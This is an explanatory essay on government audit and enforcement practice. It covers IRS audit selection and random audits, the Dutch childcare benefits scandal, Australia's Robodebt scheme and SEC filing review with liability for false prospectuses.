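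Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue rose 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026 (*Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*, Hawaii Tribune-Herald). But most enforcement revenue comes from collecting debts the IRS already knows about, and an audit can take years to bring in money, so a rise in early 2026 is weak evidence about the effect of audits that nobody started in 2025. *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026) reports that TIGTA now describes the agency's headcount as in line with its history, but adds that the cuts came fast and took many experienced employees. With fewer people, the IRS can still run its scoring and matching programs, but it can't screen as many returns or audit as many partnerships.

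### Why the score needs random audits

The IRS builds the Discriminant Function from the results of random audits. Each year, its National Research Program draws a random sample of returns, sampling some groups more heavily than others. Auditors examine these returns far more thoroughly than usual. The IRS uses the results to find which combinations of lines tend to go with unpaid tax and to update the formulas. It also uses the audit results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationwide.

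Ordinary audits could not replace this sample. Suppose landlords begin inventing repair bills, and the current formula gives repair bills no weight. Their returns score low, so no one audits them or finds the invented bills. If the IRS updated the formula using only ordinary audits, it would find no evidence against repair bills. It would get better at finding the cheating it already knew about but would keep missing this kind. A random sample includes some landlords whether or not anyone suspects them.

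For the same reason, staff can drop a return from the random sample only for reasons such as a death or a natural disaster. According to GAO, 92% of the sampled returns that staff reviewed went on to audit, compared with 51% of the returns that the score had flagged. If examiners could remove returns that looked fine to them, the sample would no longer show how often such returns are wrong.

Random audits are expensive. In fiscal 2016, they took up 22% of the time that field agents in TIGTA's study spent on individual returns. They produced about $6,900 each in extra tax, compared with about $33,800 for a combined category made up mostly of score-selected audits. TIGTA criticised the IRS for doing more random audits than planned and fewer of the others, and counted the difference as part of $262.5 million in lost assessments. IRS managers replied that they did not judge the program by dollars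 alone. They were right in that the formula used to select the higher-yielding audits depends on data from the random ones. But TIGTA's figures show that collecting this data means giving up revenue, and that loss will be harder to absorb for an agency losing a quarter of its auditors.

TIGTA also questioned how well the score works. It compared the scores of 3,430 high-scoring returns that agents had audited with the extra tax from those audits. In seven of 11 classes, the group with the highest scores did not produce the most tax on average. The IRS objected that nearly all audited returns come from the top 2% or 3% of scores, so TIGTA had compared only highly suspicious returns with each other and left out the ordinary returns that the score is supposed to separate from them. Some of the classes were also tiny, with as few as 25 returns. The formula predicts whether an audit will change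 the tax significantly, not by how much.

The objections are mostly sound, although TIGTA got similar results when it used more returns and limited the effect of very large cases. The IRS said that its random audits confirmed the formulas, but TIGTA replied, more convincingly, that the IRS had built the formulas from random audits. A formula usually fits the data used to build it, so a fairer test would build the formula without some of the random audits and see how well it predicts their results.

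Random selection also affects public trust. A taxpayer who receives one of these audits may spend weeks finding receipts without having given anyone grounds for suspicion. The only justification is that anyone could have been selected, and the taxpayer cannot check this because the audit notice looks the same whether the choice was random or deliberate. GAO warns that people who think selection is unfair may lose confidence in the IRS and comply less. An agency with a sampling plan and a record of the draw that an outsider can rerun can give them evidence that the selection was random.

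### Does anyone behave better because of audits?

Most people pay most of the tax they owe, even though an audit rate of 0.36% seems far too low to meet Becker's condition for deterrence. Someone who evades $1,000 of tax and gets caught typically pays the $1,000 plus a 20% penalty, so the expected cost of evading is 0.0036 × $1,200, or about $4.

Henrik Kleven and four co-authors ran an experiment with the Danish tax authority and published the results in 2011. From a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers, the authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The audits found that people understated income reported by employers, banks and others by about 0.3%, and income that only they reported by around 40%.

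Danes, then, were honest mainly about income they could not have hidden. A computer checks most wages, so the chance of detection is close to 100% and the audit rate hardly matters. Third parties report the great majority of Danish income, so overall evasion was small. The following year, the researchers also sent some taxpayers letters threatening either a certain audit or a 50% chance of one. Both the letters and the earlier audits led people to report more of the income that no third party reported. Neither affected how people reported the rest, which was already almost entirely correct.

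In an earlier experiment, which Joel Slemrod and two co-authors published in 2001, Minnesota wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers in 1995 to tell them that it would closely examine the returns they were about to file. Among people with low and middle incomes, reported tax rose more from the previous year for those who got the letter than for those who didn't. The effect was larger among those with a business or farm, who had more opportunity to cheat.

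People with high incomes, however, reported less tax after getting the letter. Slemrod and colleagues suggest that wealthy taxpayers with good advisers do not expect an auditor to find everything. They may expect a negotiation, where it makes sense to start low. If so, the threat of a close review leads people to report more when they think the auditor will understand their return, but may lead those who doubt this to report less.

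Neither experiment shows how much the whole country's behavior depends on the number of audits. Plumley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) try to estimate this in an IRS working paper, *The Comprehensive General Indirect Effect of Auditing Individual Income Tax Returns*. They used random audits of returns from 2006 to 2015 to measure how much each person had misreported. They then compared this with the audit rate for that person's type of return three years earlier, on the assumption that news of audits takes about that long to spread.

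When the audit rate was one percentage point higher, people understated their wages by $36 less on average, partnership income and capital gains by $447 less, and business income and rents by $392 less. This fits the Danish finding that audits matter for income that matching does not cover. But people also overstated deductions and tax credits by about $95 more each. Plumley and colleagues think some people moved their cheating to other lines of the return.

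Each dollar spent on audits brought in about $3 from the people audited and between $5 and $20 from everyone else. The drop in audits between 2009 and 2012 saved $211 million but cost at least $1.8 billion in tax. On these figures, an office that judges its audits only by the errors they find will do too few.

But these estimates are preliminary and did not come from an experiment. They rely on changes in audit rates over years when other things also changed, including a deep recession, and they do not separate out effects that hit all taxpayers in a given year. The size of the effect is less believable than its direction. The range is wide, and the figure near $20 comes from the later years alone. When Plumley and colleagues assumed a delay of two years instead of three, the return from everyone else fell to about $3.

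Plumley and colleagues acknowledge that random audits may also miss income that wealthy people hide offshore or in layers of partnerships. The Discriminant Function is trained on the results of these audits, so it cannot be trained on anything the auditors miss.

### Choosing what to predict

A 2023 study by Hadi Elzayn and co-authors, from Stanford University, the IRS and elsewhere, found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at about three to five times the rate of others. The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses. Returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit accounted for 78% of the disparity, according to the summary of the study in GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024). Among unmarried men who claimed the credit with dependents, the audit rate was about 14 times the national average for Black men and about six times for other men.

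For these returns, the IRS relies mainly on the Dependent Database rather than the Discriminant Function. The database applies rules about whether a child qualifies and flags returns that seem to break them. Elzayn and co-authors used the National Research Program's random audits to work out what would have happened if the IRS had ranked claimants differently.

An agency might have to choose between two hypothetical returns, one with a 90% chance of containing a wrongly claimed credit of $1,500 and another with a 40% chance of understating tax on business income by $20,000. It will audit the first if it wants to find errors as often as possible, and the second if it wants to recover the most tax, because the expected amount is $8,000 rather than $1,350. In the simulations, ranking claimants by the chance of finding any error led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers, as did looking only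 for wrongly claimed credits. Ranking them by the amount of underreported tax did not.

Both rankings are accurate in the sense that each predicts what it was designed to predict. The damage came from the agency's choice of what to predict, which it had reasons for. A mail audit about a child's address takes little time, while a business audit takes an experienced person many hours. Federal law also requires the agency to report on improper payments of the credit, and IRS officials pointed to high error rates among claims. Still, few people would have defended the resulting pattern of audits if someone had described it to them beforehand.

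GAO also found a problem with how the IRS measured the success of its audits. The main measure was the "no-change rate", the share of audits that leave the tax unchanged, and a lower rate was considered better. But if a taxpayer did not answer the audit letter, the IRS disallowed the credit and counted the audit as finding an error. IRS research indicated that Black taxpayers were more likely not to respond. Low-income people in general may have moved, or may not understand what they are supposed to do. Since the IRS used past results to plan new audits, it risked choosing people because others like them had not responded. Random audits are meant to avoid this danger of learning from ordinary ones. The Dutch tax authority's benefits scandal shows how much harm a tax office can do when it treats such people as cheats.

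IRS researchers confirmed the disparity and named outdated models and poor data on where children live as possible causes. Some of the Dependent Database's risk scores differed by sex, and the agency had not updated them since 2001. Real differences in error rates may also contribute, for instance if some groups have less access to good tax preparers.

In September 2023 the IRS announced that it would shift attention to high earners, partnerships and large companies and make its audits of the credit fairer. In 2024 it agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, including one to calculate the no-change rate without the unanswered letters. By then it was also testing a new scoring model, which it judged partly by the revenue found. Audits of people with incomes above $400,000 rose sharply in fiscal 2024, while audits of everyone else fell. Both declined in 2025 amid the staff cuts. Complex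 audits of wealthy people need the experienced staff who left, so the cheap audits by mail may again become the easiest to do.

### Who pays for an error nobody audited

The tax itself works like strict liability. A taxpayer who makes an honest mistake, or whose preparer makes one, still owes the unpaid tax with interest. On a joint return, each spouse normally owes the full amount, even one who signed without reading it, although the law offers some relief to spouses who had no reason to know about the error.

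This liability usually expires. The IRS generally has three years after filing to demand more tax, or six if the return left out more than a quarter of the income. There is no limit for fraud. An innocent error that nobody notices in time therefore stands, and the public bears the loss though nobody decided that it should.

Penalties for underpaying tax depend on fault. Someone who underpays through negligence, meaning they made no reasonable attempt to get the return right, owes an extra 20% of the underpayment, or $1,000 on $5,000 of missing tax. An IRS supervisor usually has to approve this penalty. The rate for fraud is 75%, but the IRS has to prove the fraud.

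A taxpayer can avoid the 20% penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith, usually by arguing that a professional gave bad advice. Courts accept this argument if the adviser was competent, the taxpayer handed over all the relevant information, and the taxpayer actually relied on the advice. But in *United States v. Boyle* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that an executor who had relied on a lawyer to file an estate tax return still owed the penalty for late filing when the lawyer missed the deadline. Checking whether a return has been filed takes no training, unlike judging a difficult point of tax law.

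For a narrow class of penalties, Congress has removed the defence altogether. The main one applies to transactions without "economic substance", which are deals that change little for the taxpayer except the tax bill. The penalty is 20%, or 40% if the return did not disclose the deal. People used to buy legal opinions on tax shelters partly as insurance against penalties, but since 2010 an opinion no longer protects them if a court finds that the deal had no substance. Congress also removed the defence for gross overvaluations of property given to charity. It chose cases in which the taxpayer usually knows what the deal is for, so being careful is not much of an excuse.

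Paid preparers have their own liability. A preparer who takes an unreasonable position on a return owes a penalty of $1,000 or half the fee, whichever is greater. If the preparer was reckless or meant to understate the tax, the penalty rises to the greater of $5,000 or 75% of the fee. Preparers may generally trust what clients tell them without asking for proof, but they have to ask questions if the information looks wrong or incomplete.

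These sums are small compared with the tax a careless preparer can lose for the government. But over half of US taxpayers used a paid preparer in 2015, and one preparer may sign hundreds of returns, so the IRS audits the clients of preparers it suspects, penalises the preparers and asks courts to stop the worst of them from working. Plumley and colleagues cite studies in which people became more compliant after the IRS visited or audited someone else who used the same preparer. An auditor who reads one return closely may therefore improve many others by the same preparer without reading them.

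## Automated debt recovery in the Netherlands and Australia

The IRS counted an unanswered audit letter as an error by the taxpayer. The Dutch tax authority and Australia's Department of Human Services went much further, demanding benefits back from people who could not prove, sometimes years later, that they had been entitled to them. This reversed the normal burden of proof, which requires an agency that claims a debt to show that the debt exists.

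### How Dutch parents lost a whole year's benefit

Dutch parents who work or study can get a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. The tax authority pays it in advance so that parents have the money when the bill arrives. It bases the payments on parents' own estimates of their income and hours of care, then works out the correct amount after the year ends. Parents who received too much then have a debt to repay. Paying before checking also makes fraud easier. In 2013, news that Bulgarian gangs had collected Dutch benefits through sham registrations caused an outcry, and parliament demanded tougher action.

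From 2013, one way the Dutch tax authority chose families to check was to score their applications with a risk model. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials did not know what had raised a score, and that one factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of citizenship discriminatory in 2020 and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

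The authority also acted against whole groups of families. In 2014 it suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud and stopped the benefits of families who used it, without first reviewing each family's case. The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the treatment of 232 of these families in 2017 and called it disproportionately harsh.

The treatment of parents after selection did even more damage. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves and prove they had done so. Suppose care cost €15,000 in a year, the benefit covered €12,000, and the parents could document only €2,500 of their own €3,000 share. The tax authority read the law as all or nothing, so these parents would have to repay the full €12,000. If the authority reduced the benefit in proportion to the missing €500, they would owe €400. Parents whom the authority accused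 of intent or gross negligence also could not get an ordinary payment plan.

### Warnings and consequences in the Netherlands

The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years, so parents who appealed usually lost. Their defeats made the authority's position look stronger. But in October 2019 the court held that the same law allowed a proportional reduction. It later acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

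In March 2017 one of the authority's own legal advisers, Sandra Palmen, wrote in a memo that it had acted reprehensibly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Managers did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

*Unprecedented Injustice*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry published in December 2020, found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself. This is Thompson's problem of many hands. Parliament had passed the law, ministers had asked for toughness, officials had stopped the payments and judges had approved the result. No one person had signed off on all of it, and each group could blame another.

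The political consequences were large but brief. The junior minister responsible for the tax authority resigned in December 2019, and the whole cabinet resigned in January 2021. Prime Minister Mark Rutte also led the next cabinet. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

The government promised each affected parent at least €30,000. Almost 70,000 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and the government has recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Parents who lost more than €30,000 can claim the rest, but these claims take much longer. Thousands of people were still waiting for a decision at the end of 2025.

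### How averaging creates a debt

Australia's scheme, which became known as Robodebt, ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records show what an employer paid someone over a longer period, often the whole financial year. The Department of Human Services used income averaging, which meant dividing this amount evenly across the fortnights in the period and treating the result as the person's actual income.

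Suppose a student works full-time from July, when the Australian financial year begins, until December, and earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. The student then stops work and studies until June on a benefit of $500 a fortnight. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $400 in a fortnight. The student earns nothing while on the benefit, reports this correctly and owes nothing. Averaging gives a different answer:

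- The employer reported $26,000 for the year, and $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight.
- On that income, the benefit should have been lower by 0.5 × ($1,000 − $400) = $300 a fortnight.
- Over the 13 fortnights on the benefit, the "overpayment" is 13 × $300 = $3,900.

The department could add a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to $4,290. The tax record and the student's report are both correct. The debt comes entirely from spreading six months' wages over twelve. Deanna Amato, who later took the government to court, had a year much like the student's.

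Averaging works if someone earns the same amount every fortnight, and the department had sometimes used it before with people who confirmed that they did. Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data for the public inquiry into the scheme, reports on Austaxpolicy that only about 5% of people with earnings on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year, and less than 3% of those on youth payments.

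### Taking staff out of the process

The department had compared benefit records with tax data for years, but only to decide which files to open. Each year it picked about 20,000 that looked most likely to contain a large overpayment. An officer then read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact figures.

Under Robodebt, the department planned to act on 866,857 differences from three financial years. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog's reproduction of the inquiry's overview, describes how the department removed the checks. People received a letter asking them to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, or could not disprove the figure, the system averaged their income and raised a debt. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, which matched the number of files it used to review in a year.

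The government said it wanted to protect the integrity of welfare payments and recover taxpayers' money. It expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, most of it from this scheme. Officials also argued that the new process would spare employers from answering requests. The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so the department deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters.

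In the department's own 2015 pilots, about 60% of people had not responded. Some had moved, and many no longer received benefits and had no reason to watch for messages. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

The expected savings also rested on a sampling mistake. Each year staff reviewed the 20,000 most suspicious files and found substantial overpayments. The department seems to have assumed that the hundreds of thousands of files they didn't review held large debts too, although the reviewed files probably contained most of the overpaid money. A random audit of a few hundred of the other files, using payslips from employers, would have given a better estimate before anyone put a figure in the budget.

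Robodebt lost money. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the government had budgeted for savings of $4.77 billion over the scheme's life. It saved about $406 million and spent $971 million running the scheme and winding it back.

### Who knew and who signed

In 2022 the government set up a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. Its report shows that many people had the chance to stop the scheme, some of them before it began. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the law. That year the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed. Some differences may have been small, so this does not mean that 95% of the debts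 were false, but it was a strong reason to investigate further.

On 20 February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, signed a memo outlining the proposal and noting that it would need a change in the law. Less than two weeks later, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging. It stated that no legislation was needed and that the way of assessing income would not change. The Royal Commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the legal advice seemed to have reversed. It also concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. Campbell called this an oversight.

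By early 2017 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with false debts. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, had raised concerns with supervisors and then wrote to Campbell directly. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, Social Services officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice and then gave a false account of how the scheme had changed since. Finn Pratt, the department's head, signed a letter assuring the Ombudsman that the scheme met legal requirements. Pratt had not seen the 2014 advice or asked whether any advice existed. The Ombudsman relied heavily on the letter, and ministers used the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme for two more years.

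In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging on this basis was not permissible. The department paid the bill but never had the draft finalised. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged tax data only in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, reached the same view.

Few of these people faced formal consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) at first declined to investigate the six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. The *Inspector's Report into the National Anti-Corruption Commission's decision not to investigate referrals* (Inspector of the NACC, 2024) mainly concerned how the commissioner had acted after declaring a conflict of interest. The investigation began in April 2025, and the NACC published the result in March 2026 (NACC, 2026).

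The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. Mark Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officers while the Cabinet proposal was being drafted, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Neither will face prosecution on the commission's referral, partly because criminal courts cannot use key admissions they made to it.

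The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. Kyabram Free Press' *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared* reports that the commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to see that the advice was misleading. This is in tension with the Royal Commission's finding, but the two bodies were answering different questions, since a minister can neglect to ask an obvious question without being corrupt. On Thompson's account, ignorance that results from such neglect still doesn't excuse the minister.

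### Liability on the person who cannot prevent the error

Strict liability makes sense when the person who pays can prevent the harm, or at least detect it more easily than anyone else. The Dutch rule came close to strict liability, since parents lost the whole benefit however careful they had been. Parents could keep receipts, but they couldn't inspect a childminding agency's books. The debt also didn't depend on the size of the error. A taxpayer who makes an honest mistake on a US return owes the missing tax with interest, while the Dutch parents in the example owed 24 times the amount they could not document.

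Robodebt was formally milder, because people could escape the debt by proving their income. But this could require payslips from up to five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had closed. The threat of a debt could not make people report more carefully either, because income averaging produced debts for people who had reported every dollar correctly.

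The department, by contrast, had legal powers to get exact figures from employers and had been using them. It stopped because checking cost money and it paid no penalty for false debts. If it had owed compensation for each one from the start, a few thousand wrong letters would have made checking worthwhile. Both states paid compensation, but only years later and out of public funds rather than the budget of the office that had made the mistakes.

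### When most people never appeal

Both agencies could point out that people were free to challenge their decisions. In Australia people could take a debt to the first level of a tribunal, and several decisions there held that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal against these rulings, but it corrected only the individual cases and did not change its practice. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other people with the same kind of debt had no way of learning about them.

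Suppose an agency raises 1,000 false debts, 50 people appeal and all of them win. If the agency corrects only those 50, it can still collect the other 950. A manager who judges the system by its lost appeals will see a 5% error rate, although every debt was false. The department made a similar mistake in public when it reported that about 80% of its first letters had led to a debt. Critics called the other 20% its error rate. Neither figure measured errors, because many of the 80% were averaged debts that nobody had checked.

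The department also avoided losing in court. When Madeleine Masterton challenged a debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, so no ruling was needed. Only Amato's case, later that year, produced a court declaration that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that individual appeals could have no effect on a failure of this kind. Its 57 recommendations included creating a body to audit automated decisions and publishing important first-level tribunal rulings.

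A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected, covered people who had never appealed. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) reports that the government raised at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 had paid back roughly $751 million. The government announced in 2020 that it would refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. It then agreed to pay a further $112 million, or about $300 for each person who had paid.

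The judge who approved that settlement in 2021 was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. The judge preferred a "stuff-up" to a conspiracy as the explanation, The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) reports. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The lawyers went back to court, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement, with up to $475 million in compensation, and wrote that the case against the officials was even stronger for the years from 2017.

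People who repaid a false debt can take a fixed $1,750 or apply for more by documenting their losses. The last payments are due by the end of July 2028. Unlike the first settlement, this one required people to register. About 125,000 did, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. That is less than a third of the number who had received unlawful debts. Any compensation left over goes back to the government.

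## The US securities regulator: selective review and liability for those who file

US securities law holds a company liable for a false filing, along with the people who signed it or used it to sell shares, because they are usually the ones best able to check it. Robodebt, by contrast, charged people for errors they could not have prevented.

Congress chose this arrangement in the Securities Act of 1933. Many states at the time let officials block an offering that looked like a poor investment, but the federal law requires only that the seller tell the truth. The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) explains that the agency does not judge whether an investment suits anyone, and that its review does not guarantee that a filing is complete or accurate. Every prospectus, the document that describes an offering to buyers, must state that the SEC has not approved the securities, and it is illegal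 to tell buyers that it has.

### How the staff choose what to read

Before 2002 no law set a minimum number of reviews, and the SEC had not reviewed Enron's annual reports for several years when the company collapsed in 2001. After the frauds at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires the SEC to review, at least once every three years, every company that regularly files reports. Lynn (2022), in *More SOX*, recalls that the division responsible had to expand greatly to do this, and that its reviews came to focus on accounting.

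Each year the staff list the companies that are due for review and choose others for an extra, "elective" review. The Act names six factors for them to consider: whether a company has made material corrections to its past results, how volatile its share price is compared with others, its market value, whether it is an emerging company with an unusual price-to-earnings ratio, whether a whole sector of the economy depends on it, and anything else the SEC considers relevant. The division keeps its other criteria secret because a company that knew them could write its reports to avoid review.

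The staff may review a selected filing in full, check only the financial statements and the discussion of them, or look at a single issue. Annual reports usually get the financial statement review. In fiscal years 2023 and 2024, two of the nine industry offices, the ones for life sciences and for energy and transportation, completed no full reviews of annual reports, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General.

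Over those two years the staff completed 6,695 reviews of annual reports, or about 3,350 a year. Reviewing a third of 7,400 companies each year would take about 2,470 reviews, so the staff did about 900 a year more than the minimum. For share offerings and mergers, they first screen the filings to decide which ones to review. They screened 9,531 and reviewed 3,352, or 35%.

Many reviews end without comments, but if a reviewer finds something unclear or doubtful, the division sends the company a comment letter. It might ask a retailer why it has reported "one-off" costs four years in a row. The company can explain, correct the filing or promise to change future filings, and the exchange continues until the staff are satisfied. The SEC publishes the letters no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends, so other companies can see what the staff object to.

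The three-year rule works partly like a random audit, because it makes the staff review companies that nobody suspects. The SEC could test its triage by comparing these compulsory reviews with the elective ones. If the elective reviews turned up no more problems, the staff's choices would be no better than selection by schedule. To find out which of their reasons for choosing a company were good, the staff would also have to record them.

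### Choices without reasons

In its August 2025 audit, the inspector general's office found that only one of the nine industry offices consistently recorded why it had picked companies for elective review. Of 43 annual-report reviews sampled, only about 40% had a record of how staff decided what to cover. The guidance on the six factors had been in draft since May 2017 and dealt only with market value. For example, nobody had defined how much a share price had to move to count as significantly volatile. An earlier inspector general's report had recommended using all six factors and issuing guidance, as Compliance Week reported at the time.

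The division's leaders replied that the managers who choose which companies to review have long experience of judging risk. That may be true, and the audit did not show that they had chosen badly. The division had also met the three-year requirement. But suppose a company collapses two years after its last review, and a Senate committee asks why the staff spent the previous spring on a competitor. If the file contains no note, the manager has to reconstruct a reason after learning how things turned out. The committee then can't tell whether the manager made an honest mistake, showed favouritism or had no reason at all.

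Secrecy makes this worse. Because investors cannot see the criteria, the main outside check comes from the inspector general and Congress, who depend on the files. Staff memory is a poor substitute for those files because people are leaving. In February 2025 more than a third of the program's staff were eligible to retire, and 27 of 299 soon left or agreed to go. Writing a one-line reason would take perhaps a minute per review, or about 56 hours a year across the division for all 3,350 reviews.

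Management accepted all three of the audit's recommendations. It promised to decide how to interpret the law by November 2025, to consider a plan for staff shortages by December, and to require written reasons for elective reviews by February 2026. The first deadline fell in the same month that staff returned from a six-week government shutdown to a backlog of new filings.

### Who pays for a false prospectus

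Before a company sells securities to the public, it files a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers can sue if, when the statement took effect, it contained a material falsehood or left out something material. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Someone who paid an offering price of $20 and sold at $12 can claim $8 a share, minus any part of the fall the defendants can show had another cause.

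The company is strictly liable. Buyers can also sue everyone who signed the statement, all the directors, the underwriters (the banks that sell the securities) and the accountants who certified part of it. The law in effect presumes that these people were negligent, but they avoid liability if they prove "due diligence", which generally means that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was true.

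Courts had said almost nothing about what counts as reasonable until the federal judge McLean (1968) decided *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp*, a case about a company that built bowling alleys. BarChris sold bonds in May 1961 and filed for bankruptcy 17 months later. Its prospectus had put unfilled orders at $6.9 million, about $4.5 million too high, and had hidden how short of cash the company was.

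Nearly every defendant had trusted somebody else. The two founders had little schooling and may not have read the prospectus, but McLean held that a director who signs is liable whether or not they read or understood it. Auslander, a bank chairman who had joined the board a month earlier, signed a signature page with no document attached. Auslander had asked about the company before joining and later believed two officers who said the prospectus was correct. McLean found this insufficient too, because a prudent person would not rely on near strangers in an important matter of their own.

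The judge found that Grant, the lawyer and director who drafted the document, was honest. But Grant had copied much of it from older prospectuses and never asked to see the contracts behind the $6.9 million. The underwriters' lawyers sent a junior colleague, who spent one day at the company, read some minutes and missed the important contracts. Seven of the eight underwriters did nothing themselves and relied on the eighth, so they were all liable.

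McLean let directors who had no reason for doubt rely on the auditor for the figures it had certified. For everything else, they had to check what was easy to check, by comparing what people told them with the original records. The auditor failed too. Its accountant did not notice that two names in the books referred to the same bowling alley, which BarChris had counted as sold but still owned. The accountant later spent 20½ hours checking for new problems, about the time a patent examiner gets for one application, but mostly asked questions and accepted the answers.

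Strict liability against BarChris was worth little once the company was bankrupt, which is a good reason to make banks and auditors liable as well. Outside directors, who do not work for the company, have less to fear than the case suggests. The law professors Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which such directors paid damages or settlements with their own money. Companies and their insurers paid the rest. Directors may also have less time to investigate than Auslander did, because companies now register securities in advance and sell them at short notice, as *Outside Director Liability for Shelf Offerings* (2009) describes.

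Even the company's strict liability has limits when the complaint is about an omission, since it apparently does not have to disclose what nobody could yet have known. In March 2026 a California court ruled against investors in the drug developer Kyverna, who complained that its offering documents had left out bad trial results. According to Bloomberg Law's *Kyverna Therapeutics Defeats Claims It Omitted Data From Its IPO* (2026), the investors had not adequately alleged that the defendants knew of the data at the time or could reasonably have discovered it.

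### Chief executives' certifications

Section 11 covers securities offerings. For annual and quarterly reports, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to each personally sign a certification that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains nothing materially false or misleading. They must also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls (the procedures meant to bring important information to them) and that they have evaluated whether these work.

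The part about controls matters most in a large company. An executive who signs for 80 subsidiaries has not read their books, but has certified that bad news would reach the top, which makes it harder to plead ignorance. Many companies therefore have lower managers certify their own figures to the chief executive, creating a chain of signatures down to someone who has seen the accounts.

An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the act was wilful. Prosecutors first used this rule against Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge accounting fraud, but Scrushy blamed subordinates and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Four years later a civil court, where the standard of proof is lower, ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. Under another section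 of the Act, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the SEC can make its chief executive and finance chief repay a year's bonuses. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that this applies even if someone else committed the misconduct.

It is hard to establish whether certification makes reports more truthful. In the summer of 2002 the SEC ordered the heads of more than 900 of the largest companies to swear to their recent accounts. Utpal Bhattacharya and co-authors found that investors reacted the same way to companies that certified on time and those that did not. But Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that bank holding companies' shares rose when the companies certified early. Banks' finances are unusually hard to judge from outside, so investors may have learned more from their certifications. Share prices reflect what investors believed,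 however, and executives could have changed their behavior without investors noticing.

Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) looked at behaviour more directly. Until 2002, companies had increasingly used accounting estimates to raise their reported profits, for instance by assuming that fewer customers would fail to pay. They did this less after the Act, but did more to raise profits by changing the business itself, such as by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. An executive can truthfully certify the resulting figures even if the decisions are bad for the company. The study can't show how much the signatures contributed to these changes, because the Act also changed the rules for auditors and raised penalties, and the scandals had frightened executives.

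### Six weeks without reviewers

The federal government was shut down for lack of funding from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and the SEC sent nearly all its reviewers home. In its *Announcement Regarding Pending Registration Statements and Offering Statements* (2025), the SEC warned companies that they would still be responsible for complete and accurate disclosure.

Normally the staff declare a registration statement effective once the company has dealt with their comments, and only then can the underwriters confirm sales. But Section 8(a) of the Securities Act makes a statement effective automatically 20 days after filing. As Davis Polk's *New SEC guidance facilitates IPOs during shutdown* (2025) explains, companies rarely use this route. They usually include a "delaying amendment", a paragraph that postpones effectiveness until the staff are ready. During a shutdown, with no staff to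 review the statement, a company could remove that paragraph and wait 20 days.

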